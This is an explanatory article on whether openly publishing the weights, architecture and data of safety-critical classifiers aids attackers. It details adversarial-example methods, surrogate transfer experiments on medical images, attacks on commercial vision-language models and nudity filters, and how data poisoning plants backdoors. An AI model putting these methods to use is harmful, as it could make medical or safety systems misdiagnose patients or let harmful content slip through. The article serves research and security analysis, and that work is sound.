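# Open publication of software, training data and methods as a safety risk for machine learning classifiers in safety-critical systems

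## The claim and the background it needs

A machine learning classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several classes, using a rule learned from labelled examples rather than written by a programmer. Classifiers flag disease in medical scans, recognise traffic signs for cars and mark suspicious objects in luggage. Some are part of safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill people. Researchers who develop classifiers often publish how they built them, sometimes in full detail. Since about 2018, some of their colleagues have worried that this openness also helps people who want to make a deployed system fail.

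### Three premises

In its strongest form, the claim is that where a classifier's error can blind a patient or crash a car, developers should keep its inner details from the public and show them, if at all, to regulators and auditors. These details include its architecture (the plan of the network), its weights (the numbers inside it), its training data and its training procedure. The argument is that the most powerful attacks start from such details, and that a developer who publishes them cannot take them back. The developer also cannot count on technical defences. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, a survey from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, knew of no general defence that reliably withstands an attacker who adapts to it. Five years later, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*,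 the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still described many of the advances in defence as empirical and limited. Equipment also stays in service for years. On this view, secrecy supplements technical defences, as it does in the advice against disclosing design specifications that Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) give in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*.

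The claim needs three premises:

1. Published information lowers the cost of an attack.
2. Attackers could not get the same information cheaply in another way.
3. The loss from easier attacks is greater than what publication gives to safety.

All three have to hold. If an attacker could rebuild the missing information in a weekend, withholding it mostly inconveniences honest readers. And if outside reviewers with full access would have caught a fault that harms patients every day, shutting them out to hinder a rare attacker does more harm than it prevents.

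"Cost" covers more than computing time. Berghoff and colleagues count how many inputs the attacker has to manipulate, how much of the work can be automated, whether somebody has to be physically present, and how much harder the attack is outside a laboratory. They add that a reasonable attacker who can reach the same goal at lower cost without touching the classifier will probably do that. Publishing a design may therefore lower the cost of attacking the classifier without changing what the attacker does, because another method, such as bribing a technician, still costs less. If such alternatives become unavailable, the attacker may turn to the classifier after all.

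### A classifier for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. A classifier for it takes a photograph of the retina and outputs a probability that the patient needs referral to a specialist. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced its approval of a device for diabetic eye disease, the first image-reading algorithm allowed to diagnose without a clinician's input.

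In the same month, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) described a classifier they had built for this task in order to attack it. It was a research model and never a product, but it is useful for explaining the vocabulary.

Finlayson and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard architecture, meaning a fixed plan of layers of simple arithmetic units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and networks of this family have tens of millions of weights. The network cannot classify photographs until training has set these weights. The training program feeds in a labelled photograph, measures how far the output is from the label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection.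 Finlayson and colleagues started with weights that somebody had already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs, rather than with random weights. They then continued the training on photographs of retinas. The earlier training on ImageNet is called pre-training.

The retinal photographs came from a public competition on the website Kaggle. The group relabelled them by whether the disease had reached grade 2, the threshold for referral, and held back the photographs of roughly one patient in eight for testing. The classifier labelled 91.0% of these test photographs correctly. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones, was 0.910, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

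A developer of such a classifier has six different things to publish or keep:

| Item | In the retinal example |
|---|---|
| Source code | The program that builds the network, trains it and prepares the photographs |
| Architecture | ResNet-50, little more than a name |
| Weights | A file with the millions of numbers that training produced |
| Training data | The Kaggle photographs with their grades |
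| Training procedure | Start from ImageNet weights, use a learning rate of 0.001, rotate and flip the photographs at random |
| Evaluation results | 91.0% accuracy and an AUC of 0.910 on patients held back from training |

A company can decide separately whether to publish each of these. It can publish a classifier's accuracy in a journal and release nothing else, or post the weights but keep the patients' photographs used for training private. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2023) note in *Balancing Transparency and Risk* that many public models come without their training data.

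Source code is the item most likely to mislead a reader who knows ordinary software, where the code determines what the program does. A classifier's code may be generic, and its behaviour depends on its weights, so two hospitals that train with identical code on different photographs will get different classifiers. An outsider therefore learns little from the term "open source" until the developer says which of the six items are public. The developer cannot withhold items that were already public, such as the ImageNet weights and Kaggle photographs that Finlayson and colleagues used.

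### Attacks and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong. In the retinal case, it is a photograph in which many pixels have been changed too slightly for a human eye to notice, but the changes flip the classifier's output from diseased to healthy or the reverse.

How an attacker finds the right changes depends on what the attacker has. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the architecture and weights, runs a private copy of the classifier, and computes which changes move its output most. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, and may or may not be able to send photographs to the target and see its output. Such an attacker can still train a surrogate model as a stand-in for the target, compute the changes on the surrogate, and try them on the target. Transferability is the degree to which changes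 computed on the surrogate also work on the target.

Finlayson and colleagues tried white-box and black-box attacks on their retinal classifier. The white-box attack reduced its accuracy from 91.0% to 0.00%, and the black-box attack, which used a surrogate model, reduced it to 0.01%.

The second figure shows that, on this task, an attacker who already has the architecture and the training data gains almost nothing from the weights. It doesn't show that hiding weights is pointless in general, because the black-box attacker's surrogate had the same architecture as the target and, as Bortsova and colleagues point out, the early black-box studies of medical classifiers all trained surrogate and target on the same data. The weights also made more difference for the experiment's other two classifiers, where the surrogate attack left an accuracy of 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on photographs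 of moles, against zero for the white-box attack.

The terms for how much an attacker knows are not always used in the same way. Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" only for an attacker with full knowledge, including the training data, and "black-box" for one with minimal knowledge or none. A "gray-box" attacker falls between the two and might know the architecture but not the weights, or have the weights but not the training data. By these definitions, the surrogate attack on the retinal classifier was a gray-box attack. The gray-box cases matter here because they correspond to the separate choices a developer makes about what to publish. The NIST report also explains that researchers study white-box attacks, despite how much they assume, to test a system against the worst case. If a developer publishes everything, anyone can obtain the knowledge that such an attack requires.

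Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker slips altered items into the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. For example, someone might add retinal photographs with a small mark in one corner to a public collection, all labelled healthy. A classifier trained on them could perform normally in every test and still label any diseased eye healthy if its photograph has the mark. This kind of planted behaviour is called a backdoor. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign has a yellow sticky note on it. Backdoors are hard to find afterwards because nobody can work out a network's behaviour by reading its weights, and ordinary test images don't contain the trigger.

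A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The 2018 preprint describes two for the retinal classifier. In one, an insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever the classifier confirms the disease adds noise to mildly positive photographs so that fewer patients qualify. In the other, an ophthalmologist sticks a specially computed patch on the camera lens so that the classifier labels every eye positive. Both attackers handle the photographs or the camera as part of their normal work, so they don't need to break in. They lack knowledge of the classifier, so a published design would help them most. An outsider would also need access to the images, which published weights don't provide.

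### Safety, security and the word "certified"

Hintersdorf and colleagues define safety as robustness against malfunctions that arise without malice, and security as robustness against intentional attack. If the retinal classifier misses disease, the patient goes blind whatever the cause. The miss is a safety failure if it happens because the clinic bought a new camera that renders colours differently, and a security failure if it happens because an insurer doctored the photograph.

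Testing a classifier for accidental errors does little to protect it against deliberate attacks. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, stress that adversarial noise has almost no chance of arising by accident, so a classifier can do very well on thousands of ordinary photographs and still fail on every doctored one. The distinction between safety and security also complicates the third premise. Publication harms security by helping attackers, but much of the good it might do is for safety, because outsiders can find faults like the camera problem. Any verdict on publication has to weigh the risk of an attack that may never happen against the harm from errors that occur without an attacker.

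"Certified" has two meanings that are easily confused. A certified system is a product that a regulator or approval body has authorised for use, as the FDA did with the device of 2018. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee about a model's outputs, for example that no change smaller than a stated size to a given photograph can alter the answer. A product can be authorised without having this guarantee. Berghoff and colleagues doubted that anyone would ever be able to certify formally that an arbitrary AI system operates correctly. They imagined regulatory approval as something closer to a driving test, which enforces a certain standard but does not promise that the driver will never cause an accident.

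### Where the worry comes from

Tampering with a classifier's input is older than the current kind of neural network. Researchers described it formally in 2004, when they studied how spammers got past spam filters by padding messages with innocent words. About a decade later, other researchers found that tiny changes to an image could fool the best image classifiers.

The 2018 preprint extended the concern to medicine and argued that attacks might be easier there. Clinics take images in a standard position with standard exposure, so an attacker does not have to allow for changes in light and angle, as an attacker of a self-driving car would. Nearly all of the most successful published methods adapted one of a small set of networks pre-trained on ImageNet, so an attack built on one is more likely to transfer to another. Hospital software is also hard to replace. As late as 2013, most US hospitals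 recorded diagnoses with a coding scheme from 1978, although its successor had come out in 1990. The preprint also contains an early form of the case against publication. It said that most developers would probably make their architectures public for transparency, and that this would allow more targeted attacks.

The 2019 policy article in *Science* is mostly about why people would deceive a medical classifier. American doctors earn more when insurers approve more claims, and Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues put medical fraud at $250 billion. They imagined an insurer that requires a classifier's confirmation before it pays for removing a mole. Dishonest doctors respond by sending in pictures of other people's moles, and when the insurer starts checking identities, they move on to adversarial noise. A company testing a drug could also alter the images taken after treatment. A well-meaning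 physician, sure that a patient needed an opioid, might word the record to get past an algorithm that would refuse the prescription.

This is a persuasive reason for vigilance but thin evidence, and the article itself reports that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this sort in health care. Fraud can injure patients. The preprint mentions a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than three thousand unnecessary procedures, though he did not need to fool a classifier to do it.

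Neither paper recommends that developers keep their designs secret, and the preprint's own code was posted publicly. Both papers instead propose storing a digital fingerprint of each image at the moment of capture, so that an investigator can check later whether somebody changed it. This works equally well whether or not the classifier's design is public, though it would miss a patch on the lens. The *Science* article also warns that rules made too early could lock medicine into an inaccurate threat model.

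Hintersdorf and colleagues, three computer scientists in Darmstadt, made the general argument about openness in 2023. Where architecture, weights and training procedure are public, they wrote, attackers have an advantage over those who face a closed model, because they can work out an adversarial example on their own machine and then use it on the deployed system. They granted that all the attacks they discuss remain possible to some extent without such access and only become harder. Their paper is an overview without experiments and does not measure how much harder, though the first two premises depend on the size of that difference. They disagreed with the third premise, at least for large language and image-generating models, whose publication they thought does more good than harm. They did not give a separate judgment on classifiers used in clinics or cars.

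## What a published design gives an attacker

An attacker who has the weights saves much work, because the calculation that produces an adversarial example is nearly the same as the one that trained the network. It is less clear how much an attacker gains from smaller disclosures, such as the name of an architecture or a line in a paper saying that training started from ImageNet weights.

### Computing an attack from the gradient

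Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on a photograph. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and change the pixels to increase the error. To find out how to change them, the attacker computes the gradient of the error with respect to the input, a list of numbers showing how the error would respond to a small increase in each pixel value. Standard training software computes this gradient in one backward pass through the network.

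Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, x′ is the altered image, y is the correct label and θ stands for the network's weights. L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. It is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. ∇ₓ L is the gradient just described. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, and ε (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker allows in any pixel value. Each pixel value moves up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss.

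Goodfellow and colleagues changed the output of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, by altering each pixel by the smallest step an ordinary image file can record (ε = 0.007). On handwritten digits they used a much larger change, a quarter of the range from black to white. One of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

A single step relies on the gradient staying the same along the way, which is only roughly true. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

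xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

In this formula, xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the size of a step. Π moves any pixel value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit, so the finished image obeys the same limit as with FGSM. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, without extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using gradients alone would find much worse errors. If they are right, an attacker who has the weights doesn't need a lucky starting point or many attempts to find errors nearly as bad as any such attack could find.

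A white-box attack needs θ and the architecture, because both formulas contain θ and the architecture determines how L depends on it. The calculation does not use the training data or the evaluation results. Source code can also help, because a program usually crops and rescales a photograph before passing it to the network. An attacker who can only submit the original file has to find changes that survive this processing, which is easier with the code.

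### What partial knowledge is worth

A classifier far simpler than a neural network might read 10,000 pixel values, multiply each by a weight, add up the products, and refer the patient if the total is above zero. In this example, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 0.02.

One pixel can then move the score by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, which is too little to matter. But an attacker who knows the sign of every weight can change all 10,000 pixels in the useful direction and move the score by 2. If an attacker picks the directions by tossing a coin, the changes mostly cancel. The average shift is zero and the standard deviation is 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of the informed attacker's shift.

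Now suppose the attacker has a poor copy of the classifier, with 60% of the signs right and 40% wrong. Six thousand pixels push the score the right way and four thousand push it back, which leaves 2,000 × 0.0002 = 0.4. That is a fifth of the full shift, but it is also twenty times the standard deviation of random noise. And 60% is a low bar, since coin tosses already get half the signs right. (An attacker who knew 60% of the signs for certain and guessed the others would have about 80% right, and would shift the score by 1.2.)

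A shift of 0.4 cancels the referral if the patient's score is 0.3, but not if it is 1.5. The attacker can make up for poor knowledge with a larger alteration. Changing each pixel by 0.1 instead of 0.02 restores the full shift of 2, though the change is easier to see if somebody looks at the photograph.

The informed attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the size of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues derived that the attacker's shift equals ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs, whereas the effect of random noise grows only with the square root of that number. A colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 inputs. With weights of equal size, the informed attacker's shift would be nearly 900 times that of random noise, compared with 100 times in the example.

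Real networks are not linear, though, and researchers dispute Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that they are close enough to linear for this to explain adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks it measured were less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption behind the claim. The example's numbers are therefore not a reliable guide to a real classifier. Many small changes to the input can still add up to a large change in the output, and PGD accounts for some of the curvature by recomputing the gradient.

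*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a rival explanation by Ilyas and others. They propose that a classifier learns any pattern in the training images that helps predict the label, including fragile patterns that a tiny change can erase or reverse. If so, the weakness comes from the data, and two developers who train on similar images could produce classifiers with the same weakness. Under either explanation, an attacker without the weights would try to build a classifier similar to the target.

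### Why an attack on one model works on another

An attacker who lacks θ can train a surrogate model and use its weights in the formula instead. An early result from Goodfellow and colleagues suggests that this may weaken the attack only slightly. They trained twelve networks on handwritten digits, using different random numbers for each, and combined them into one classifier. Its error rate was 91.1% on images computed against all twelve networks and 87.9% on images computed against only one. Their explanation was that an altered image only has to lie far enough along one of the many directions that raise the loss, rather than at a precise point.

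Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, made the idea exact. Write g for the target's gradient at some image and h for the surrogate's. The attacker knows only h, and makes a change of length ε in that direction. (Length here means the overall size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and not a limit on each pixel.) If the target's loss is roughly linear over so short a distance, it rises by

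ε · (h · g) / ‖h‖

The product h · g multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. An attacker with the weights would use g itself and raise the loss by ε‖g‖. Dividing the first increase by the second gives

R = (h · g) / (‖h‖ ‖g‖)

which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. R is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the linear example, a surrogate with 60% of the signs right has an R of 0.2, and 0.2 times the full shift of 2 is the 0.4 found above.

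Publishing the weights sets R to 1. Any other published item helps the attacker only as far as it lets them build a surrogate with a larger R. A target with a longer g has a steeper loss and is easier to attack through any surrogate, but keeping the design secret does not change the length of g. Demontis and colleagues add that the surrogate should be stable. If retraining it on a fresh sample of images would change its loss greatly, an attack computed on it partly exploits accidents of one training run, which do not carry over to the target.

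They tested this on handwritten eights and nines and on harmless and malicious Android programs. For the digits, they trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 others, and never queried a target. The closer the surrogate's gradient was in direction to the target's, the closer the transferred attack came to the white-box attack. On average, the best surrogates were simple models trained with a penalty on complexity, and they did about as well when trained on a fifth of the images.

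Demontis and colleagues concluded from that last result that an attacker needs almost no knowledge of the model, only a small amount of similar data. This is a strong conclusion to draw from small models. Their neural networks for the digits had two hidden layers of 50 units each, while a typical retinal classifier has tens of millions of weights.

Keeping the target's weights secret still hinders an attacker who has a good surrogate, because R depends on g and nobody can calculate R without those weights. An insurer's employee with a surrogate can alter a photograph but must submit it to find out whether it works, and a failed attempt may attract attention. If the weights are published, the employee can check every photograph before submitting it.

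### Three medical tasks

The theory leaves open how much each disclosure raises R for a real medical network. Bortsova and colleagues measured something close to this by varying what the surrogate had in common with the target. Their three tasks were finding diabetic retinopathy that needs referral, in 88,702 photographs from the same Kaggle competition that Finlayson and colleagues used; recognising 14 kinds of abnormality in 112,120 chest X-rays; and detecting spread of breast cancer in 327,680 small images cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes. For each task they trained networks of two common architectures, Inception-v3 and Densenet-121, starting some from ImageNet weights and others from random weights.

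In this experiment, the attacker can alter images but can't query the target network or access its weights, and aims to cause any wrong answer. The alterations were computed with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), and the altered images were fed directly to the target network.

Each pixel value could change by at most 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or one hundredth of the full range. Bortsova and colleagues chose this limit because it was the largest that still looked subtle in all three kinds of image. They judged this by eye, and wrote that a blinded study with medical experts would have been better. Larger changes did more damage. On the lymph node images, FGSM reduced the AUC from 0.87 to 0.70 with a limit of 0.01, to 0.56 with 0.02 and to 0.33 with 0.06. They contrast this with earlier white-box work on medical images, where far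 smaller changes had nearly the full effect. An attacker who has the weights can therefore also make changes that are harder to see. This matters less for a system that diagnoses without a clinician, if nobody sees the image.

Any disturbance might confuse a classifier, so the experiment needed a control. Bortsova and colleagues took each computed alteration and shuffled it, moving its values to random positions in the image. The amount of change stayed the same and only the pattern was lost. With the limit of 0.02, shuffled noise left the AUC of the retinal classifiers at 0.85, against 0.86 on clean images, and had no measurable effect on the other two tasks. The damage came from the pattern. (With FGSM and a limit of 0.06, shuffled noise did reduce the retinal AUC to 0.73, so part of the damage at that strength is plain corruption of the image.)

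The table shows the target's AUC when the target and surrogate were trained on the same images. Each AUC under attack is averaged over the two attack methods and the two architectures.

| Target's starting weights | Surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
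| ImageNet | Random, same architecture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | Random, different architecture | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Random | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random | Random, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random | Random, different architecture | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random | ImageNet, same architecture | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random | ImageNet, different architecture | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

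An AUC of 0.00 means that the classifier ranked practically every diseased eye below every healthy one. This agrees with the near-total failure that Finlayson and colleagues had reported for a surrogate that had the same architecture and was also pre-trained. The other rows show how much of that failure depended on pre-training. When neither network is pre-trained, the retinal target's AUC still falls to 0.44, slightly worse than chance, but the ranking is no longer almost completely reversed. When only the target is pre-trained, the attack achieves little and the AUC stays at 0.80, even though the surrogate has the target's architecture and was trained on the same photographs. On the retinal task, knowing whether the developer started from ImageNet weights helps an attacker more than knowing the architecture.

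Chest X-rays show the same pattern, but more weakly. A pre-trained target's score falls from 0.78 to 0.31 with a matching surrogate and to 0.50 with one of a different architecture. When both models are randomly initialised, the score falls from 0.75 to 0.48 and 0.64 respectively. A wrong assumption about pre-training weakens the attack less here, since a randomly initialised surrogate still reduces the pre-trained target's score to 0.55.

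On the lymph node images, the effect reverses and the attack carries over better without pre-training. Pairs of the same architecture end at 0.61 when pre-trained and 0.41 when randomly initialised.

Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pre-trained networks are alike because they keep some of what they learned from ImageNet. Identical starting weights cannot be the whole reason, because attacks also carried over better between pre-trained networks of different architectures, which cannot start from the same weights. The researchers also note that pre-training helped attacks carry over most on the task where it improved accuracy most. Accuracy rose by 0.08 on the retinal task, by 0.03 on chest X-rays and not at all on lymph nodes. Their explanation is plausible, but three tasks are few for a correlation. And if networks keep nothing useful from ImageNet on the lymph node task, pre-training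 should make no difference to how well attacks carry over, but it made them carry over worse.

### A surrogate trained on other patients

In the comparisons so far, the attacker had the developer's own training images. To test attacks without them, Bortsova and colleagues divided each collection into two halves with no patient in common. They trained the target on one half and surrogates on all or half of the other. All networks in this comparison started from random weights.

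| Surrogate's architecture and training images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, equal number of other images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same architecture, half as many other images | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different architecture, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, equal number of other images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
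| Different architecture, half as many other images | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

When the attacker used the same architecture as the target, the attack was always weaker without the developer's images. On the retinal task, the number of images the attacker had also mattered. About 39,000 photographs of other patients brought the target's score down to 0.56, while about 19,500 brought it down only to 0.75. This seems to conflict with Demontis and colleagues, whose surrogates did as well with a fifth of the data. Their own explanation could reconcile the two results, because those surrogates were simple and stable, and a large network trained on too few images is neither. When the architecture also differed, lacking the developer's images made a substantial difference only on the retinal task.

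A second experiment more closely resembles the situation of a small company with a private image collection. The target had only a tenth of the usual training images, about 3,900 retinal photographs, and the attacker had ten times as many from other patients. With pre-training on both sides, the attack reduced the target's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13 if the architectures matched and to 0.45 if they differed. Keeping the photographs private protected this classifier very little, because both sides had started from the same public weights.

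Without pre-training, the attack on the small retinal classifier had almost no effect (the AUC was 0.61 before and 0.60 after), but a classifier with so low an AUC is hardly worth using or attacking. The attack affected the pre-trained classifiers for the other two tasks much less than the pre-trained retinal one. Even with a matching architecture, the AUC fell only from 0.69 to 0.58 on chest X-rays and from 0.79 to 0.73 on lymph nodes. Pre-training now made the lymph node classifier slightly more vulnerable, the opposite of the earlier result, so the reversal was not stable.

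### Secret choices that are easy to guess

Bortsova and colleagues base their advice against disclosing designs on these results, but the inference has a gap. Their tables show how much it helps an attacker to use a surrogate that resembles the target rather than one that does not. Keeping the design secret prevents that resemblance only if the attacker guesses the design wrong.

Pre-training makes a large difference on the retinal task, but an attacker could guess it without a published design. A model is either pre-trained or not, and Bortsova and colleagues call pre-training a common design choice in medical imaging, so an attacker who knows nothing about a retinal product would assume it. The architecture is harder to guess, though there are still not many possibilities if developers keep to popular ones. With two architectures and two kinds of starting weights, as in this experiment,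 the attacker would have four surrogates to train, which takes computing time but no inside knowledge. The attacker could also look for one alteration that fools all four. Bortsova and colleagues did not test an attacker who guesses or combines surrogates in this way.

Keeping an ordinary design secret therefore protects less than it appears from the tables. Secrecy would protect an unusual design more, but the developer would have to build one and might lose accuracy. Giving up pre-training, for example, lowered the retinal classifier's AUC from 0.94 to 0.86 with no attacker present. An attacker can't guess private training images the way they can guess an ordinary design. Keeping the images private gave real protection to the networks that started from random weights, but very little to the small pre-trained retinal classifier.

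Two other features of the experiment suggest that attacks on real products would be weaker than the tables show. The photographs of "other patients" came from the same collection as the developer's, with the same mix of cameras and the same graders. An attacker with photographs from a different hospital would probably build a worse surrogate. The altered images also went directly into the network, whereas a product might crop or compress them first.

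Two architectures are also a small sample. Bortsova and colleagues cite a comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers in which attacks carried over only within a family of related architectures. In their own experiments, however, attacks carried over between Inception-v3 and Densenet-121, particularly when both were pre-trained. How much an attacker gains from knowing the architecture may depend a good deal on which architectures are compared.

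### From public models to closed products

The medical experiments date from 2020 and 2021 and used research models as both target and surrogate. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacked products then in use without knowing their architecture or weights. The targets were mainly vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text. They included GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2.

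Zhang and colleagues used several public CLIP-type models as surrogates. A CLIP model turns a picture or text into a list of numbers, and gives similar lists to a picture and a caption that fits it. The attacker picks a picture to alter and something for the target model to mistake it for. PGD then adjusts the pixels until the public models' lists for the picture resemble their lists for the chosen substitute. Zhang and colleagues ran 15,000 steps against all the surrogates together, usually limiting the change in each pixel value to 8/255, which is about 3% of the range and three times what Bortsova and colleagues allowed. They deliberately chose an old method to show how little an attacker needs.

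Researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Moon landing, so that they resembled the phrase "fake news", then asked six models, five times each, whether the event was real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 37.5% of its answers, the lowest share, compared with 67.5% for GPT 5.4 and 100% for a Gemini model. In another test, the researchers altered portraits of ten famous people to resemble one another. Four models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the person the attacker had chosen in only 22% to 54%. Causing some error is easier than causing a particular one, but this difference disappears when a classifier has only two classes, such as "diseased" and "healthy", because any error on a diseased eye produces the label "healthy".

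Zhang and colleagues took ten explicit pictures that two commercial nudity detectors, both ordinary classifiers, had flagged with an average confidence above 98%, and made a hundred altered versions that resembled dolls and teddy bears. Neither detector flagged the altered pictures, and both rated them neutral with an average confidence above 90%. They also altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to resemble a prenatal supplement. Five models then answered in all five attempts that it was safe to take during pregnancy, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug. This test used a single picture and needed a limit on alterations four times as large, because the models could read the text on the package.

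This agrees with the main finding of the medical experiments, that attacks carry over from public models to a target whose design the attacker doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to low-level image representations that different architectures share, which is close to Bortsova and colleagues' explanation for the effect of pre-training. Zhang and colleagues could not check their explanation because they couldn't see inside the products. They also didn't vary the attacker's knowledge, so their figures don't show how much more damage published weights would have done. They chose the pictures by hand, though an attacker could do that too.

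The other difference is the type of image the targets classify. Public models for everyday pictures are plentiful, but an attacker on a retinal or X-ray classifier has fewer surrogates to choose from. The target's developer does not control which surrogates are public, however. Bortsova and colleagues posted the code and every trained model from their experiments, so anyone can download a pre-trained retinal surrogate.

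## What published training data gives an attacker

Published training data also helps an attacker who wants to corrupt a classifier before anyone installs it. The attacker can tamper with a public dataset before a developer downloads it. An attacker who knows what a developer's dataset contains can also design a few extra examples tailored to that dataset, then look for a way to add them.

Tampering with a public collection threatens every developer who uses it, including those who publish nothing. Developers who publish their own photographs after training face a smaller risk of poisoning, because nobody can poison a classifier that is already trained. The risk rises again if they later retrain with new photographs, some of which come from a person who has studied the published ones.

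### How poisoned examples change a classifier

Suppose an attacker wants a retinal classifier to pass one particular diseased eye as healthy. A crude method is to add a photograph of that eye to the training data with the label "healthy". Training then shifts the weights until the network gives that answer for the photograph, and probably for a few others like it. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a data collector who renames a picture of a fighter jet "passenger jet". Lohn thinks such mislabeling may be too easy to detect. The attacker would also need control over the labels, which in a hospital would normally come from the graders.

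A stealthier attacker leaves the labels correct. They slightly change the pixels in a photograph of a healthy eye until it produces nearly the same values in the network's inner layers as the diseased eye. A grader still labels the photograph healthy. During training, the network learns to classify that pattern of values as healthy, so it can misclassify the diseased eye as well. In one demonstration that Lohn describes, slightly altered but correctly labelled pictures of frogs made a classifier mistake planes for frogs.

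A small mark in the corner of a photograph, for example, can trigger a backdoor. The backdoor forms because every training photograph with the mark shows a healthy eye and has the label "healthy", so the network learns to rely on the mark.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss both attacks. One wrong answer among 10,000 test photographs changes the accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. A backdoor stays hidden even if the developer tests on photographs from the poisoned collection, because the marked photographs show healthy eyes and the classifier correctly labels them healthy.

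### How few examples are enough

For a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values, it is possible to prove that one poisoned example can be enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, considered training that minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y (w · x))

Here w is the list of weights, and the sum runs over the training images x. The label y is +1 for one class, say "healthy", and −1 for the other. C sets how much errors count compared with keeping the weights small.

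In the simplest case, the attacker uses pixels that are zero in every ordinary photograph, such as the corner pixels when the retina appears as a disc on a black background. Let u be a pattern of length 1 in one corner. The attacker adds a single image, r · u, with the label +1. This image is black except for the pattern, which has strength r. The corner weights affect the error on this image only. If r² is greater than 1/C, training sets them to u/r, which gives the poisoned image a score of r · (1/r) = 1 and an error of zero. All the other weights are the same as they would have been without the attack.

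The attacker adds B copies of the poisoned image to a photograph of a diseased eye, which raises the photograph's score by B · r · (1/r) = B. If no ordinary photograph scores below −B, every photograph altered in this way scores at least zero and is classified as "healthy". The poisoned classifier gives the same answers as a clean one on unaltered photographs, so testing it on more of them doesn't reveal the poisoning.

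The general theorem applies even without an unused corner. The attacker picks a random direction, which in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to the training data, and makes the poisoned example strong enough to outweigh any remaining overlap. The attacker needs to know the number of training examples, the architecture, the training method and its settings, and bounds on the size of the inputs and on the output. For neural networks, they also need a bound on how sharply the output can change near the poisoned example. They don't need to see any training images, so keeping the photographs private is no defence against this attack. Much of what they do need is the sort of detail researchers routinely report in a methods section.

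The proof applies less to real image collections than the paper's title suggests. A black picture with a bright pattern in the corner would look odd to anyone who saw it, and Peinemann and colleagues explicitly left open whether a filter would catch their poisoned example. In the general case, the poisoned example must also be stronger for larger training sets, but an image file has a maximum pixel value. However, the attack succeeded every time on standard collections, including handwritten digits and small everyday pictures, with far weaker examples than the theory requires.

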